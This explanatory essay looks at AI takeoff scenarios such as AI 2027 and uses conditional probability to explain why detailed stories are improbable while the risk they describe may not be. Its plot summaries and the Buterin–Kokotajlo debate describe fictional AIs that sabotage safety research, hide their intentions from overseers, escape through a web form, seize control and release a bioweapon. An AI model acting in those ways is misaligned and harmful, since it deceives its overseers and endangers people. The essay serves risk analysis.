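# Detailed stories of AI takeoff: why each is improbable and what they can still teach about risk

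## What is an AI takeoff scenario, and how likely do its authors say it is?

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability at important work to ability far beyond it. Much of the writing on the subject is about whether this change would be quick or slow. Most writing about takeoff consists of estimates and arguments, such as probability distributions for the year in which AI will match human workers, models of how fast research would speed up afterwards, and essays on what governments should do. A smaller part consists of scenarios, each a written account of one possible course of events, with the steps in order and usually with dates.

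A long scenario is a conjunction, which is a claim that several things all happen. "A company automates programming in 2027, and a foreign government steals its best model in the same year" joins two claims. It can never be more probable than either claim alone, because every future in which both things happen is also a future in which each of them does. A long scenario joins hundreds of claims. The people who write scenarios know this, and the best known among them say openly that events will almost certainly not go the way they have described. They still publish details as specific as the month of an event and the vote count in a committee, so it matters what exactly they are asserting.

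### The plot of AI 2027, and how it came about

The best-known takeoff scenario is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, put online on April 3, 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked on governance at OpenAI. He wrote it with Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the competitive forecaster Eli Lifland, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them livelier. Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox, introducing a podcast episode about the group's later work, say millions of people have read it. Vice President JD Vance read it too, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

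The story begins in mid-2025 with clumsy AI agents that order food and write code. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, focuses on systems that speed up AI research, and by early 2026 its model Agent-1 makes the company's algorithmic progress 50 percent faster than it would be without AI help. China, short of chips, gathers its computing power in one guarded zone, and in February 2027 its spies steal the weights of Agent-2, the numbers that make up the trained model. In March OpenBrain has a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any programming task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. From then on AI systems do most of the work of building their successors. By September Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies of it make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Agent-4 is also misaligned, meaning that training has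 left it with goals other than the ones its developers wrote down, and it plans to build a successor that serves those goals. There are warning signs but no proof. For example, copies of Agent-4 do better at some safety research when testers add noise to the model, as if it had been sabotaging the work. In October a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the New York Times, and the government puts its own people on a joint Oversight Committee with OpenBrain's leaders. The committee must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while a Chinese rival is two months behind.

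From here the story has two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on, and a few quick fixes remove the warning signs without solving the underlying problem. Agent-4 builds a successor loyal to itself, the government and the military come to depend on that successor, robots build more robots, and in 2030 the AI releases a bioweapon that kills almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, according to the AI Futures Project's summary, OpenBrain brings in outside researchers and switches to a design whose reasoning humans can read. It ends up with a superintelligence (an AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task) that obeys a small committee of executives and officials, who use their power in a way that is largely good for the world.

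Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* in chronological order. They drafted the period up to mid-2025, asked what would happen next, drafted the following period, and continued until they reached an ending. In the preface to the PDF edition, they say they then scrapped the draft and started over "many times", and they concede that much of the result is guesswork. When they reached the events of 2027, they would stop writing and run tabletop exercises, role-playing games in which participants act for governments, companies or AI systems. They ran about 25. Kokotajlo said in Jasmine Sun's interview *forecasts vs. fiction* (2025) that they had considered turning the record of a game directly into the scenario, but they used the games for ideas and wrote the story from scratch. More than 100 people, including think-tank researchers and congressional staffers, commented on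 a December 2024 draft.

Separate supplements to the story cover computing power, the date of the superhuman coder, the speed of takeoff, the goals that AI systems might acquire, and security. According to Lifland in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a long podcast interview of August 2026, the team carried its compute figures straight into the story and picked the AI's goals from a list of hypotheses that became the goals supplement. He said the forecasts of timelines and takeoff speed came later, when moving the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting. They had some influence on the spacing of the milestones, but mainly set out the authors' reasoning for a plot that already existed. An error in the timelines model therefore does less damage to the story than it would if the model had generated the dates, but the model also gives those dates less support than its detail suggests.

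Up to the end of 2026, the AI Futures Project mostly extrapolated straight-line trends in computing power, algorithmic improvements and benchmark scores. After that, AI systems in the story begin to speed up AI research, and the group warns that this is inherently much harder to predict. Over 2027, the fictional systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming all humans at everything. The group calls that pace roughly its median guess and thinks it could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower, so the same progress might take anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

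The authors say that their goal was predictive accuracy and that the scenario is not a recommendation. Lifland told AXRP that plenty of people had said some sort of AI takeover could happen, but hardly anyone had worked out what it would look like. A concrete scenario lets people point to the specific step they disagree with, and it reaches readers who would never finish an abstract argument. The group offered prizes for rival scenarios and received about 15, most of which Kokotajlo described as very low quality.

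### What the authors say about its probability

Sun raised with Kokotajlo the objection that a story told as "this, and then this, and then this" becomes very unlikely as its steps accumulate, while giving readers an illusion of certainty. Kokotajlo accepted the premise, saying that "the probability of literally this scenario happening is extremely small" and that it shrinks with each added claim. But he expected a lot of broad similarity between the story and what actually happens. He had said much the same in the month the scenario was published, on a podcast of the legal site Lawfare, Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues' *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (2025). There he said that the scenario was the future that seemed most likely to him and Lifland, but that the real one would probably be quite different in many ways.

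The most likely story can still be improbable, because "most likely" here compares it with other equally detailed stories. If there are a million such stories, one can be far more likely than any other and still have almost no chance of coming true.

The year in the title was likewise only the most likely one. In November 2025 the AI Futures Project added a note to the site saying that 2027 had been the authors' modal, or single most likely, year for artificial general intelligence when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later. The median is the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20 percent chance, gives every other year less than that, and puts 55 percent on the years after 2029. Her modal year is 2027, but she thinks the event will probably come after 2029. The title therefore did not mean that the authors thought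 artificial general intelligence would probably arrive by 2027. Lifland's own median for the superhuman coder was 2030. Kokotajlo's median was close to the story's timeline when the writing began but had moved later by publication, and the group has since changed its forecasts again.

Lifland describes the aim more carefully than "best guess". He told AXRP that the team wanted the scenario to be as plausible as it could be at its level of detail. Vague statements are safer but less useful, so the team included specific claims that it thought unlikely. Lifland's example is the misaligned AI's goals. The story needed the AI to want something in particular, and the team chose the hypothesis that it comes to value, for their own sake, things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as knowledge and influence. Lifland recalled giving that hypothesis perhaps 10 or 20 percent, though it was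 still the team's leading candidate.

He also explained why the authors did not write down the most likely event at every step. If each month has a 3 percent chance of something really wild, the most likely outcome for any one month is that nothing wild happens, and a writer who always picks the most likely outcome produces two years of calm. But if the months are independent, the chance of at least one wild event in 24 months is about 52 percent, so the calm story is slightly more likely than not to be wrong. A believable scenario has to contain some surprises, each improbable in itself, because the real future will contain some too. In hindsight, Lifland thought *AI 2027* perhaps had too few. He also admitted that the team had never worked out in detail what it was optimising for, so "best guess" is a less precise label than it looks.

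Lifland said that he and his co-authors tried to write what they thought most likely about timing, misalignment and the extent of government involvement, but had to fill in the finer details. Some of these details could be removed without affecting the argument. Vance wins the 2028 presidential election in the story, for example, but Kokotajlo told Sun that he was not confident Vance would even run. They asked people in Washington, nobody knew, and they picked someone. Other details matter more. In the plot, OpenBrain's systems stop reasoning in English and start passing themselves dense strings of numbers that humans cannot read. The AI Futures Project notes that if the systems that first automate AI research still think in mostly faithful English, misalignment will be much easier to spot and the whole story becomes "importantly different and more optimistic". The story presents both kinds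 of detail in the same tone, with little sign of which ones matter.

### Four kinds of scenario

At the workshop where Kokotajlo began his first scenario, the organisers asked everyone to write a short account of the future of AI. Some participants wrote dated timelines starting in the present, while others invented a character and described a day in her life in 2035. Takeoff stories still vary in this way. A dated, confident narrative looks much the same whatever its author meant by it, so it helps to sort the stories by what each author claims.

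*AI 2027* is a best guess at what will happen, which Kokotajlo calls a scenario forecast. He contrasts this with fiction, whose authors mostly write to entertain or to prove a point, not to represent reality correctly. A best guess should be judged on accuracy. Before the fact, a critic can ask whether another equally detailed story is more likely, and after the fact, anyone can compare the forecast with events. Objecting that a particular detail is improbable is weak, since the same is true of every competing story. The slowdown ending is a best guess about what would happen if humans stayed in control, though the authors thought the race ending more likely.

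Some stories illustrate a mechanism. In Gwern's *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), a scientist at the fictional firm MoogleBook starts training a research model called HQU in "20XX". During training, HQU comes to model itself as an agent in the world. It reads an old text about Clippy, an evil AI that makes paperclips, and starts to give weight to the possibility that it is Clippy. It works out that seizing control of its own reward signal would bring it enormous reward, and it escapes through a badly coded web form. By the end of the week it is buying up cloud computers with money from a cryptocurrency fraud. Gwern labels the story fiction and offers it to help readers imagine a hard (very fast) takeoff that relies only on effects researchers already knew about in 2022. The story should therefore be judged by whether each step could follow from those effects. It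 depends on luck more than once, which would count against a forecast but hardly matters here, because the story is meant to show that no new kind of technology is needed. A critic would have to show that one of the steps does need it, for instance because training of this sort could not give a model any working idea of itself.

A third sort of author deliberately picks a bad case, as in *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025). The case has to be possible, and probable enough that the size of the harm justifies preparing for it, even if things will probably go better. If it meets that standard, readers can use it to find where some precaution would have prevented the harm.

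The newest kind of scenario is the recommendation. In July 2026 the same group published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China reach a verified deal to delay superintelligence to 2040. The announcement, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction", and Scott Alexander, in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), describes it as a wish list. A critic can refute such a plan by showing that governments could not carry it out even if they wanted to, or that the result would be worse than some alternative, but not by showing that it will probably not happen. By calling the plan plausible enough to aim for, the group accepts the burden of showing that governments could carry it out.

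A single work can mix these kinds. *AI 2040* includes an ordinary forecast that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without decisive action by the two governments. That forecast can be tested for accuracy, like anything in *AI 2027*, but the plan around it cannot. Readers who see a catastrophe and a happy ending side by side also tend to take the happy one for advice, which worried the group enough that it added a box to *AI 2027* headed "The slowdown ending is not a recommendation". The group disagreed with many of the choices the characters make in that ending, and Lifland says that humanity gets luckier there than it should.

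## Why is a detailed chain of events so improbable?

In *forecasts vs. fiction*, Kokotajlo describes the future as a branching tree of possibilities, with *AI 2027* as one path through it. *AI 2027* could follow only one branch at each fork. The probability of any particular path is the product of the probabilities of taking the right branch at each fork along it.

### Multiplying along the chain

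For three events A, B and C, probability theory puts this in the chain rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Three events from the plot of *AI 2027* can serve as an example, with invented probabilities. A is that by the end of 2027 an American company has an AI that is better at AI research than any human. B is that the company has such an AI and it is misaligned. C is that a committee of officials and executives sees the warning signs and votes to keep using the AI.

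P(A) is the probability of the first event as things look today, say 10 percent. P(B given A) is a conditional probability, the probability of B in a world where A has already happened. This is the share of futures with A that also contain B, say 60 percent. P(C given A and B) is the probability of C in futures where the committee has a superhuman and misaligned researcher, and perhaps a foreign rival close behind. If half of those committees vote to carry on, the probability of all three events is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 3 percent.

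A published scenario has many more steps. Suppose a story has twelve turning points, and each has an 80 percent chance of going as written if all the earlier ones did. That would be an impressive record for anyone predicting politics and technology several years ahead. The chance that all twelve go as written is 0.8¹², or about 7 percent. Now suppose the author also places three of the events in two-month windows, and each event is equally likely to fall at any time in a given year. Each date then has one chance in six of being right. Dividing 7 percent by six three times leaves about 0.03 percent, or roughly one chance in 3,000.

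Dates can lower a story's probability more than its events do. If each of the twelve turning points had a 95 percent chance, the undated story would have a 54 percent chance of coming true, but adding the three dates would cut that to a quarter of one percent. *AI 2027* has a separate chapter for each month from January to October 2027, so even a reader who accepts the whole plot should give the dated version a very small probability.

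These figures change as time passes. Once a step has happened as written, its factor becomes 1, so a reader who has seen six of the twelve turning points come true should give the remaining six a 26 percent chance of all happening. If any step fails, the exact story can no longer come true. Kokotajlo and his co-authors ran into both cases while drafting. They worried about having to predict the 2024 presidential election, then realised that it would be over before they published. As Kokotajlo remembers it, an early draft also had SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, passing. The governor vetoed the bill, and the published story has no meaningful AI regulation.

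### Steps that depend on each other

Every factor after the first has to be conditional, and people often forget this because the unconditional numbers come to mind more easily. In the example above, the chance that a misaligned superhuman researcher exists by the end of 2027 is only 6 percent as seen from today, because A has to happen first. The chance of the committee's vote is only 3 percent, because A and B both have to happen first. Someone who multiplies 10, 6 and 3 percent gets about 0.02 percent instead of the correct 3 percent, because she has counted the improbability of A three times and that of B twice.

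A jar of beans shows how large this error can become. The beans are all red, all green or all blue, with equal chances, and someone draws a hundred of them. The first bean has one chance in three of being blue. Multiplying one third by itself a hundred times gives a number with 47 zeros after the decimal point. But if the first bean is blue, the other 99 must be blue too, so the chance of drawing a hundred blue beans is one third.

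The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a calculation of the first sort in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* (2025). He supposed that the catastrophe in *AI 2027* needs eight critical conditions and gave each a 5 percent chance, which he considered very generous. For simplicity, he assumed that the conditions were statistically independent, meaning that none makes any other more or less likely. He put the chance of all eight at about 4 in 100 billion and concluded that he was far more likely to be hit by an asteroid. He did not specify the eight conditions, but the hurdles he discusses include reliable AI agents, a new way for models to reason and remember, machines with motives of their own, and humans who don't fight back.

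These conditions are not independent. In the AI Futures Project's story, each AI system speeds up the research that produces the next one. Agent-2 triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, and Agent-3 quadruples it. If Agent-2 arrived on time, research would be moving faster, and Agent-3 would be more likely than it looks today. Reliable research agents by the end of 2025 would also have been evidence that AI was an easier problem than Marcus thought, giving him reason to raise his estimates even for later steps the agents did not help bring about.

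Marcus himself argues that every later statement in *AI 2027* depends on capable research agents arriving by the end of 2025. Suppose that this first step had a 5 percent chance, and that each of the other seven had a 50 percent chance given the ones before it. The chance of all eight happening would be about 0.04 percent, which is still tiny but is ten million times his figure. The 50 percent is only an assumption, and I have no evidence for it.

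The gap between the two totals comes entirely from the conditional probabilities, which Marcus did not estimate. His case against the first step does not depend on the multiplication. He points to a record of broken promises in AI, such as the driverless cars that people in 2012 expected by 2017, and the 2023 claim that language models would stop making things up within months. That record is a reason to give a step a low probability. He also objects that the scenario doesn't give a probability for each longshot. Such a list would have helped if each probability had assumed that the earlier steps happened.

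Dependence between events can also make a chain less likely than it would be if the events were independent. In the story's chapter on mid-2026, Chinese leaders debate whether to steal Agent-1 at once or wait for a better model. They may only be able to steal once, because OpenBrain would notice the theft and tighten its security. If two thefts each had a 30 percent chance and were independent, the chance of both would be 9 percent. If the first theft instead cut the chance of the second to 5 percent, the chance of both would be 1.5 percent.

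### How finely a story describes events

The claim that China steals the weights of a leading American model in 2027 becomes less probable with each added detail. *AI 2027* puts the theft in February, and a box in the text adds that the thieves copy the model from about 25 servers, that each server leaks about 4 percent of it, and that the active part of the operation takes less than two hours. Each detail rules out futures in which China steals the weights in some other way, even though the theft matters just as much to the plot.

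Real events are also improbable when described in enough detail. Each possible order of a shuffled pack of cards has about one chance in 8 × 10^67 of coming up, but some order has to. Similarly, if someone in 2020 had correctly predicted the next five years month by month, including names and vote counts, her account would still have had almost no chance of coming true when she wrote it. A tiny probability therefore doesn't count against a story by itself.

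Marcus wrote that the future is vastly more likely to differ from *AI 2027* than to match it exactly. He is right, but the same is true of any story of that length, because he is comparing one path with all the others combined. He expected systems like Agent-1 to spend years as demos that still needed debugging. That prediction covers many possible futures, and its probability is the sum of theirs. If he had written it out in as much detail as *AI 2027*, with the month of each disappointing launch and the name of each company that ran out of money, it would have been extremely improbable too.

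The fair comparison for a detailed story is with equally detailed rivals. A story with a one in a million chance of coming true is a hundred times more likely than a story with a one in a hundred million chance, even though both will almost certainly turn out wrong.

Which story comes out as most likely also depends on which questions the author asks, and in what order. Suppose she thinks there is a 30 percent chance that an advanced AI ends up with the goals its developers intended, and she lists seven other goals it might have, at 10 percent each. If she picks the most likely item on this list, her story will have an aligned AI, even though she thinks misalignment is more than twice as likely. Her story will have a misaligned AI if she first asks whether it is aligned, and only then which goals it has. Lifland's account to AXRP is closer to the second method, with misalignment decided before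 the specific goal.

### The likeliest path can be an unusual one

If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the most likely sequence of a hundred tosses is all heads, because heads is more likely than tails on every toss. But even that sequence is extremely unlikely. A typical run has about 40 tails, which can be arranged in so many ways that some mixed sequence is almost certain to come up, although each one is less likely than a hundred heads.

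Lifland's example of a 3 percent monthly chance of something really wild works the same way. If the months are independent, the path with no shocks over three years has a probability of about 33 percent. A path with one shock in a particular month, and none in the other 35, has a probability of about 1 percent. The path with no shocks is the most likely single path, about 32 times as likely as any path with one shock. But the chance of at least one shock is about 67 percent, and the chance of exactly one, in any month, is about 37 percent, still higher than the chance of none. A story meant to resemble most possible futures should include about one shock.

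Real shocks tend to cluster because one can set off another, as when a war causes a financial crisis. If the average chance of a shock stays at 3 percent a month, clustering raises the chance of three years without one somewhat above 33 percent, and it makes the bad periods worse.

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risk of human extinction from AI, thought *AI 2027* had too few shocks. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), his own most likely timeline has humans mostly losing control in 2028, but he calls the scenario "unrealistically smooth". In the real world, he writes, superpowers start wars with their neighbours, governments put tariffs on computer chips, and important chief executives turn out to be criminals.

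The plot supports his complaint, because several times a big disruption seems possible but does not happen. In mid-2026 Chinese officials discuss blockading or invading Taiwan but do neither. In February 2027 someone in Washington suggests nationalising OpenBrain, and the president holds off. American cyberattacks on the Chinese project fail to do serious damage. In October the White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive, then backs down when employees protest. Each time, the quiet outcome may well be the most likely. But if each had an 80 percent chance, given that the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all four would be only about 41 percent.

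This would have been hard to fix. Harms concedes that adding a couple of strange events would make the story's level of strangeness more realistic but its details less so, and Lifland told AXRP that each such event would have given critics more to attack.

Another method would be to choose each month's events at random from a list of possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. The result would look more like real history, but it would no longer be anyone's best guess, and a second draw would produce a different story. One such story would reveal little about which shock to expect, but comparing a dozen would begin to show which parts of the plot stay the same under most shocks.

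### Modal and median dates

Leaving out the shocks also tends to make a story too fast. A breakthrough can save at most the time a step would have taken, but a war or a strict law can delay the step for years. The AI Futures Project set outer limits of five times faster and five times slower for the progress of 2027. The faster pace would save less than ten months, while the slower one would add four years.

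Suppose AI development has to pass through three stages, one after another, whose lengths are independent. Each stage has a 50 percent chance of taking one year, a 30 percent chance of taking two years, and a 20 percent chance of taking four years. An author who picks the most likely length for each stage will write a three-year story. That is the most likely single path, but its probability is only 12.5 percent.

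| Total time | Probability | Probability of finishing by then |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 4 years | 22.5% | 35.0% |
| 5 years | 13.5% | 48.5% |
| 6 years | 17.7% | 66.2% |
| 7 years | 18.0% | 84.2% |
| 8 years or more | 15.8% | 100% |

The most likely total, or mode, is four years. Any one of the three stages could be the one that takes two years, which makes three paths at 7.5 percent each, and together these are more likely than the single three-year path. The median is six years, because that is when the chance of having finished passes 50 percent. If the work starts at the beginning of 2025, the same beliefs put the end of the step-by-step story in 2027, the modal year in 2028, and the median year in 2030.

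The size of the gap depends on how the stages are connected. If all three always took as long as one another, the three-year path would have a 50 percent chance, and the mode and the median would both be three years. The gap appears when a delay can affect one stage without affecting the others.

Published forecasts can be lopsided in the same way. In his MIRI essay, Harms noted that forecasts for artificial general intelligence on Metaculus and Manifold, two public prediction websites, both peaked around the end of 2027 but had medians in 2031. In *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), Scott Alexander suggested thinking of the story as "an 80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that he saw about an 80 percent chance of a slower course of events. Harms predicted that the story would seem too fast in hindsight, because some unlikely event it had left out would happen anyway. He wished the warning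 about this had been more visible, since it was mostly in places like the first footnote.

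## Does a low probability for the story mean a low probability of the danger?

*AI 2027* has almost no chance of coming true as written, but it warns of a much broader danger, that humans lose control of AI and never get it back. This is an outcome class, meaning all the courses of events that end in the same kind of result, and the story's race ending is one of them. The probability of an outcome class is the sum of the probabilities of all the separate routes to it, so it can be large even if every route is improbable. The improbability of one story therefore doesn't show whether the probability of the whole class is large or small.

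### Adding up the routes

Suppose there are twenty ways for humans to lose control, each with a 2 percent chance, and at most one of them can happen. The chance that humans lose control is then 40 percent. If a critic proves that one of the ways is impossible, 38 percent is left.

Even 38 percent may be slightly too low, because it assumes that every future on the refuted route now turns out well. If the critic has ruled out the route but learned nothing about the other possibilities, she has to scale the remaining 98 percent of futures back up to 100, which raises the total to 38.8 percent. And if an AI that found this route blocked would take another one, the total stays at 40 percent.

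Now suppose that all twenty routes begin with the same event, in which a company builds a powerful misaligned AI. This event has a 50 percent chance, and if it happens, each route has a 4 percent chance. Each complete route still has a 2 percent chance, and the total is still 40 percent. But if new research cuts the chance of the shared event to 5 percent, the total falls to 4 percent. A critic who refuted the routes one at a time would have to refute eighteen of the twenty to lower the total that far.

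The reasons for refuting routes therefore matter more than the number refuted. If a critic refutes five routes for unrelated reasons, 30 percent is left. But if all five fail because they need factories that humans could switch off, she should check whether the other fifteen need such factories too.

The Effective Altruism Forum's reference page *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls a risk conjunctive if several conditions must all hold for the disaster to happen, and disjunctive if any one of several conditions is enough. It adds that real disasters can mix the two. For example, humans might lose control if an AI is misaligned and nobody notices, or if a dictator uses an obedient AI to seize power.

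### Which steps does the ending depend on?

A step in a story is load-bearing if the ending would not follow without it. We can test a step by changing it, letting the rest of the story adjust in the most plausible way, and checking whether the ending still happens. The rest of the story must adjust because almost any ending fails if one event changes and all the characters carry on as before. The test compares the probability of the ending with and without the step.

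In the story, China is well behind until it steals Agent-2's weights, which brings it close enough that the committee is afraid to pause. If the theft had failed, OpenBrain would have had a longer lead and could have investigated the warning signs at less risk. The extra time could make a real difference. Lifland told AXRP that the team tried for a while to write a good ending in which solving alignment takes more than a two- or three-month slowdown, but couldn't make the politics realistic.

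But the theft matters to the ending mainly because it creates a close rival, and that rival could come from somewhere else. The story has only one leading American company because, as Lifland remembers it, OpenAI was probably ahead when the writing began in early 2024. He now thinks a close race between several companies is more likely, and that it could make the pressure worse because the companies wouldn't trust each other. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the committee has a 60 percent chance of carrying on with a close rival and 40 percent without one, and that there is a 70 percent chance of a close rival even without the theft. Removing the theft, one of the most dramatic events in the plot, then lowers the chance of carrying on only from 60 to 54 percent.

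The AI takeover depends on Agent-4 being misaligned. If it had the goals its developers intended, it would have no reason to build a successor loyal to itself. Its exact goal can vary, since an AI with almost any ambitious goal of its own could use the same power. The safety techniques that OpenBrain tries can vary too. Lifland said they were included as "an existence proof" of something plausible, and that the team wasn't at all confident that these specific things would happen.

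This step also has less modelling behind it than some less important ones. The closest the team came to a numerical forecast for alignment was its list of possible AI goals. When asked how the team had decided that the AI would be misaligned, Lifland said it was probably just the team's median view at the start. He described himself as "generally confused" about the chance that alignment would go well. Good evidence that alignment is easy could therefore weaken the argument far more than evidence that China couldn't have copied the weights in two hours.

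Some bad endings would be possible even if alignment were easy. In the slowdown ending, a small committee controls the obedient AI and uses its power fairly well, but another committee might not.

### Buterin's objection to the bioweapon

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AI releases a dozen quiet-spreading biological weapons in major cities in mid-2030, lets them reach almost everyone, and then triggers them with a chemical spray. In *My response to AI 2027*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2025) objects that the leading AI becomes enormously powerful while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. He points out that the scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and a world with medicine that good should also be much better at stopping a pandemic.

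He roughly estimates that cleaner air might cut the transmission of airborne diseases fourfold, tests that immediately tell people they are infected might cut it threefold, and even a simple boost to the immune system might cut it by a factor of 1.5. He thinks the combined factor of 18 would be enough to stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, including measles. Constant genetic sequencing of environmental samples would make it hard for a new pathogen to spread unnoticed. He accepts that a biological war with an AI would still be extremely dangerous. But if the attack had a high chance of even partly failing, an AI that already held a powerful position might decide not to risk it.

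Whether this matters depends on whether the reader is asking about human extinction or loss of control. Lifland said the ending was "overdetermined" once people defer to misaligned AIs that run everything, and the bioweapon was just the mechanism the team chose. He puts the point of no return at the end of 2027, more than two years before the attack. He also gives less than a 50 percent chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone, since keeping humans alive would take very few of its resources, though he said many of the authors were close to 50 percent when they wrote the story. The probability of extinction therefore depends on whether the AI decides to kill people but not on which weapon it chooses, and the probability of losing control depends on neither.

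However, Buterin objects to more than the weapon. He says his defences would work only if local authorities outside the leading AI's control run physical security, the AI can't hack everyone's defences at once, and it doesn't control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves. He thinks all three conditions are achievable. For example, developers could use AI to find bugs in their software before releasing it, and people could run AIs on their own devices that are loyal to them and warn them about manipulation. If he is right, the leading AI would face capable opponents, and the story's ending depends on there being none.

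In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo (2025) answered that in the race ending nobody works out how to make an AI loyal to anyone. He agreed that careful preparation could foil any particular attack if a rival company had an aligned superintelligence. But he expected power to be too concentrated by then, and feared that defenders even six months behind would lose. Tom Davidson, a researcher who has modelled takeoff speeds, replied that rolling out physical infrastructure takes years, so a six-month lag seemed fine. Lukas Finnveden pointed out that if several superintelligences were all misaligned, they would probably work together against humanity and divide the spoils.

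They also disagreed about whether a misaligned AI could hold back defensive technology without getting caught. Davidson suggested that OpenBrain's staff could ask the AI for the fifty most promising defensive projects and have human experts draw up their own list. A good idea missing from the AI's list would be suspicious. Kokotajlo thought the AI could fund plenty of impressive projects while leaving out the ones that would stop it, and that employees would never agree on whether the omissions were evidence of bad intentions. When Finnveden pressed him, he conceded that things would be different if everyone at OpenBrain distrusted the AI.

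Buterin makes a good case against the attack scene. Kokotajlo, who partly accepts it, expects reality to be less clean, perhaps "a messy war", and says the team was under pressure to keep the story short and simple. Buterin's case against the ending depends on some AI nearly as capable as the leading one being on the side of humans, and he deliberately avoids the debate about whether superintelligent AI is dangerous by default. He and Kokotajlo agree that slower AI progress would leave more time to build defences.

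### The multiple-stage fallacy

Critics of AI risk sometimes estimate the danger without relying on a single detailed story. They list only the broad stages that any catastrophe would have to pass through, give each stage a probability, and multiply the probabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, thinks this method tends to make events look much less likely than they are. He called this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy.

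He was criticizing the election forecaster Nate Silver's forecast about Donald Trump. In August 2015, according to New America's *Democracy's Revenge*, Silver described "six stages of doom" that awaited Trump's campaign and gave him a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. If Trump had a 50 percent chance of surviving each stage, his chance of surviving all six would be about 1.6 percent. Trump won the nomination the following year.

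Harms quotes Yudkowsky's breakdown of the fallacy in a long reply to a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. It has three parts:

- People don't change their minds enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have happened.
- They overlook other ways of reaching a stage, so that not everything on the list has to happen.
- They prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list can make anything look unlikely.

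Suppose a forecaster in 2015 thinks there is a 90 percent chance that Trump's support is shallow, in which case he has a 40 percent chance of surviving each stage. She thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it is solid, in which case he has a 95 percent chance each time. His chance of surviving the first stage is therefore 45.5 percent. If she fails to update her view of his support after each stage he survives, and uses 45.5 percent for all six, she gets a 0.9 percent chance that he survives them all.

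But each time Trump survives a stage, she should become more confident that his support is solid. After three stages, she should be about 60 percent confident of this and give him a 73 percent chance of surviving the fourth. By the sixth stage, that chance is 89 percent. On her own assumptions, his chance of winning is 7.7 percent, more than eight times what she got by using her first-stage probability for every stage.

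In politics too, an outcome can come about by more than one route. Trump lost the Iowa caucuses, the first contest of 2016, and still won the nomination. Sticking to middling probabilities can also make an estimate far too low. A forecaster who never goes above 80 percent for any stage will give a ten-stage event at most an 11 percent chance, even if the event is nearly certain.

Silver's actual forecasts did rise as Trump survived. Kiwiblog's *How 538 got Trump wrong* (2016) quotes his own list of them: 2 percent in August, about 7 percent by the beginning of December, and 12 or 13 percent a month later. Silver said that he had no statistical model behind the early numbers and that this may have been most of the problem. One nomination is weak evidence about a method, since events with a 2 percent chance should happen one time in fifty. The case is better as an illustration of the fallacy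 than as proof that staged estimates are usually too low.

Multiplying the probabilities of the stages is valid if each probability takes the earlier stages into account. The product is the probability of the catastrophe if the catastrophe requires every stage, and a minimum if there are other routes to it. A critic who calls an estimate an example of the multiple-stage fallacy still has to show which stage's probability is too low or which route is missing.

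### Carlsmith's six stages

The best-known staged estimate of AI risk comes from Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), he estimated the probability that, by 2070, AI systems seeking power for themselves would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning one that permanently ruins humanity's prospects. He considered systems that make plans, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as hacking, persuasion or military strategy.

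He put the probability that all six stages happen at about 5 percent, an estimate he called "highly-unstable". Lifland went through the same stages in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* and got 30 percent. His figures follow, each assuming that the earlier stages have happened.

| Stage | Lifland's probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes feasible to build such systems by 2070 | 65% |
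| There are strong incentives to build them | 90% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still want to use | 75% |
| Some misaligned systems, once in use, seek power in very damaging ways | 90% |
| They end up disempowering humanity | 80% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Scenarios that don't fit all six of Carlsmith's stages account for little of the gap between the two totals. Carlsmith said he might add "a percentage point or two" for power-seeking scenarios of this kind. Lifland predicted about 35 to 40 percent for any catastrophe involving AI, whether or not it fitted the stages. By both men's estimates, roughly three quarters or more of the risk comes from scenarios that fit all six.

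The rest of the gap comes from the probabilities of the stages, which don't have to differ much. Six stages at 61 percent multiply to 5 percent, while six at 82 percent multiply to 30 percent. Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10 percent a year later, according to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of his report. Raising six equal stages from 61 to 69 percent would produce that change. His original 5 percent was therefore not precise enough to rule out a risk two or three times as large.

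Lifland suspected that Carlsmith's framing of the question pushed the probability estimates down. The stages lead readers to ask whether a particular AI system or set of systems will disempower humanity. But to be safe, the world has to reach a state in which no company or government releases such a system. If ten developers each had an independent 10 percent chance of releasing one, the chance that at least one would is about 65 percent. Readers who picture a single developer could easily miss this. Lifland also thought readers would be reluctant to assign very high probabilities to stages that might deserve them.

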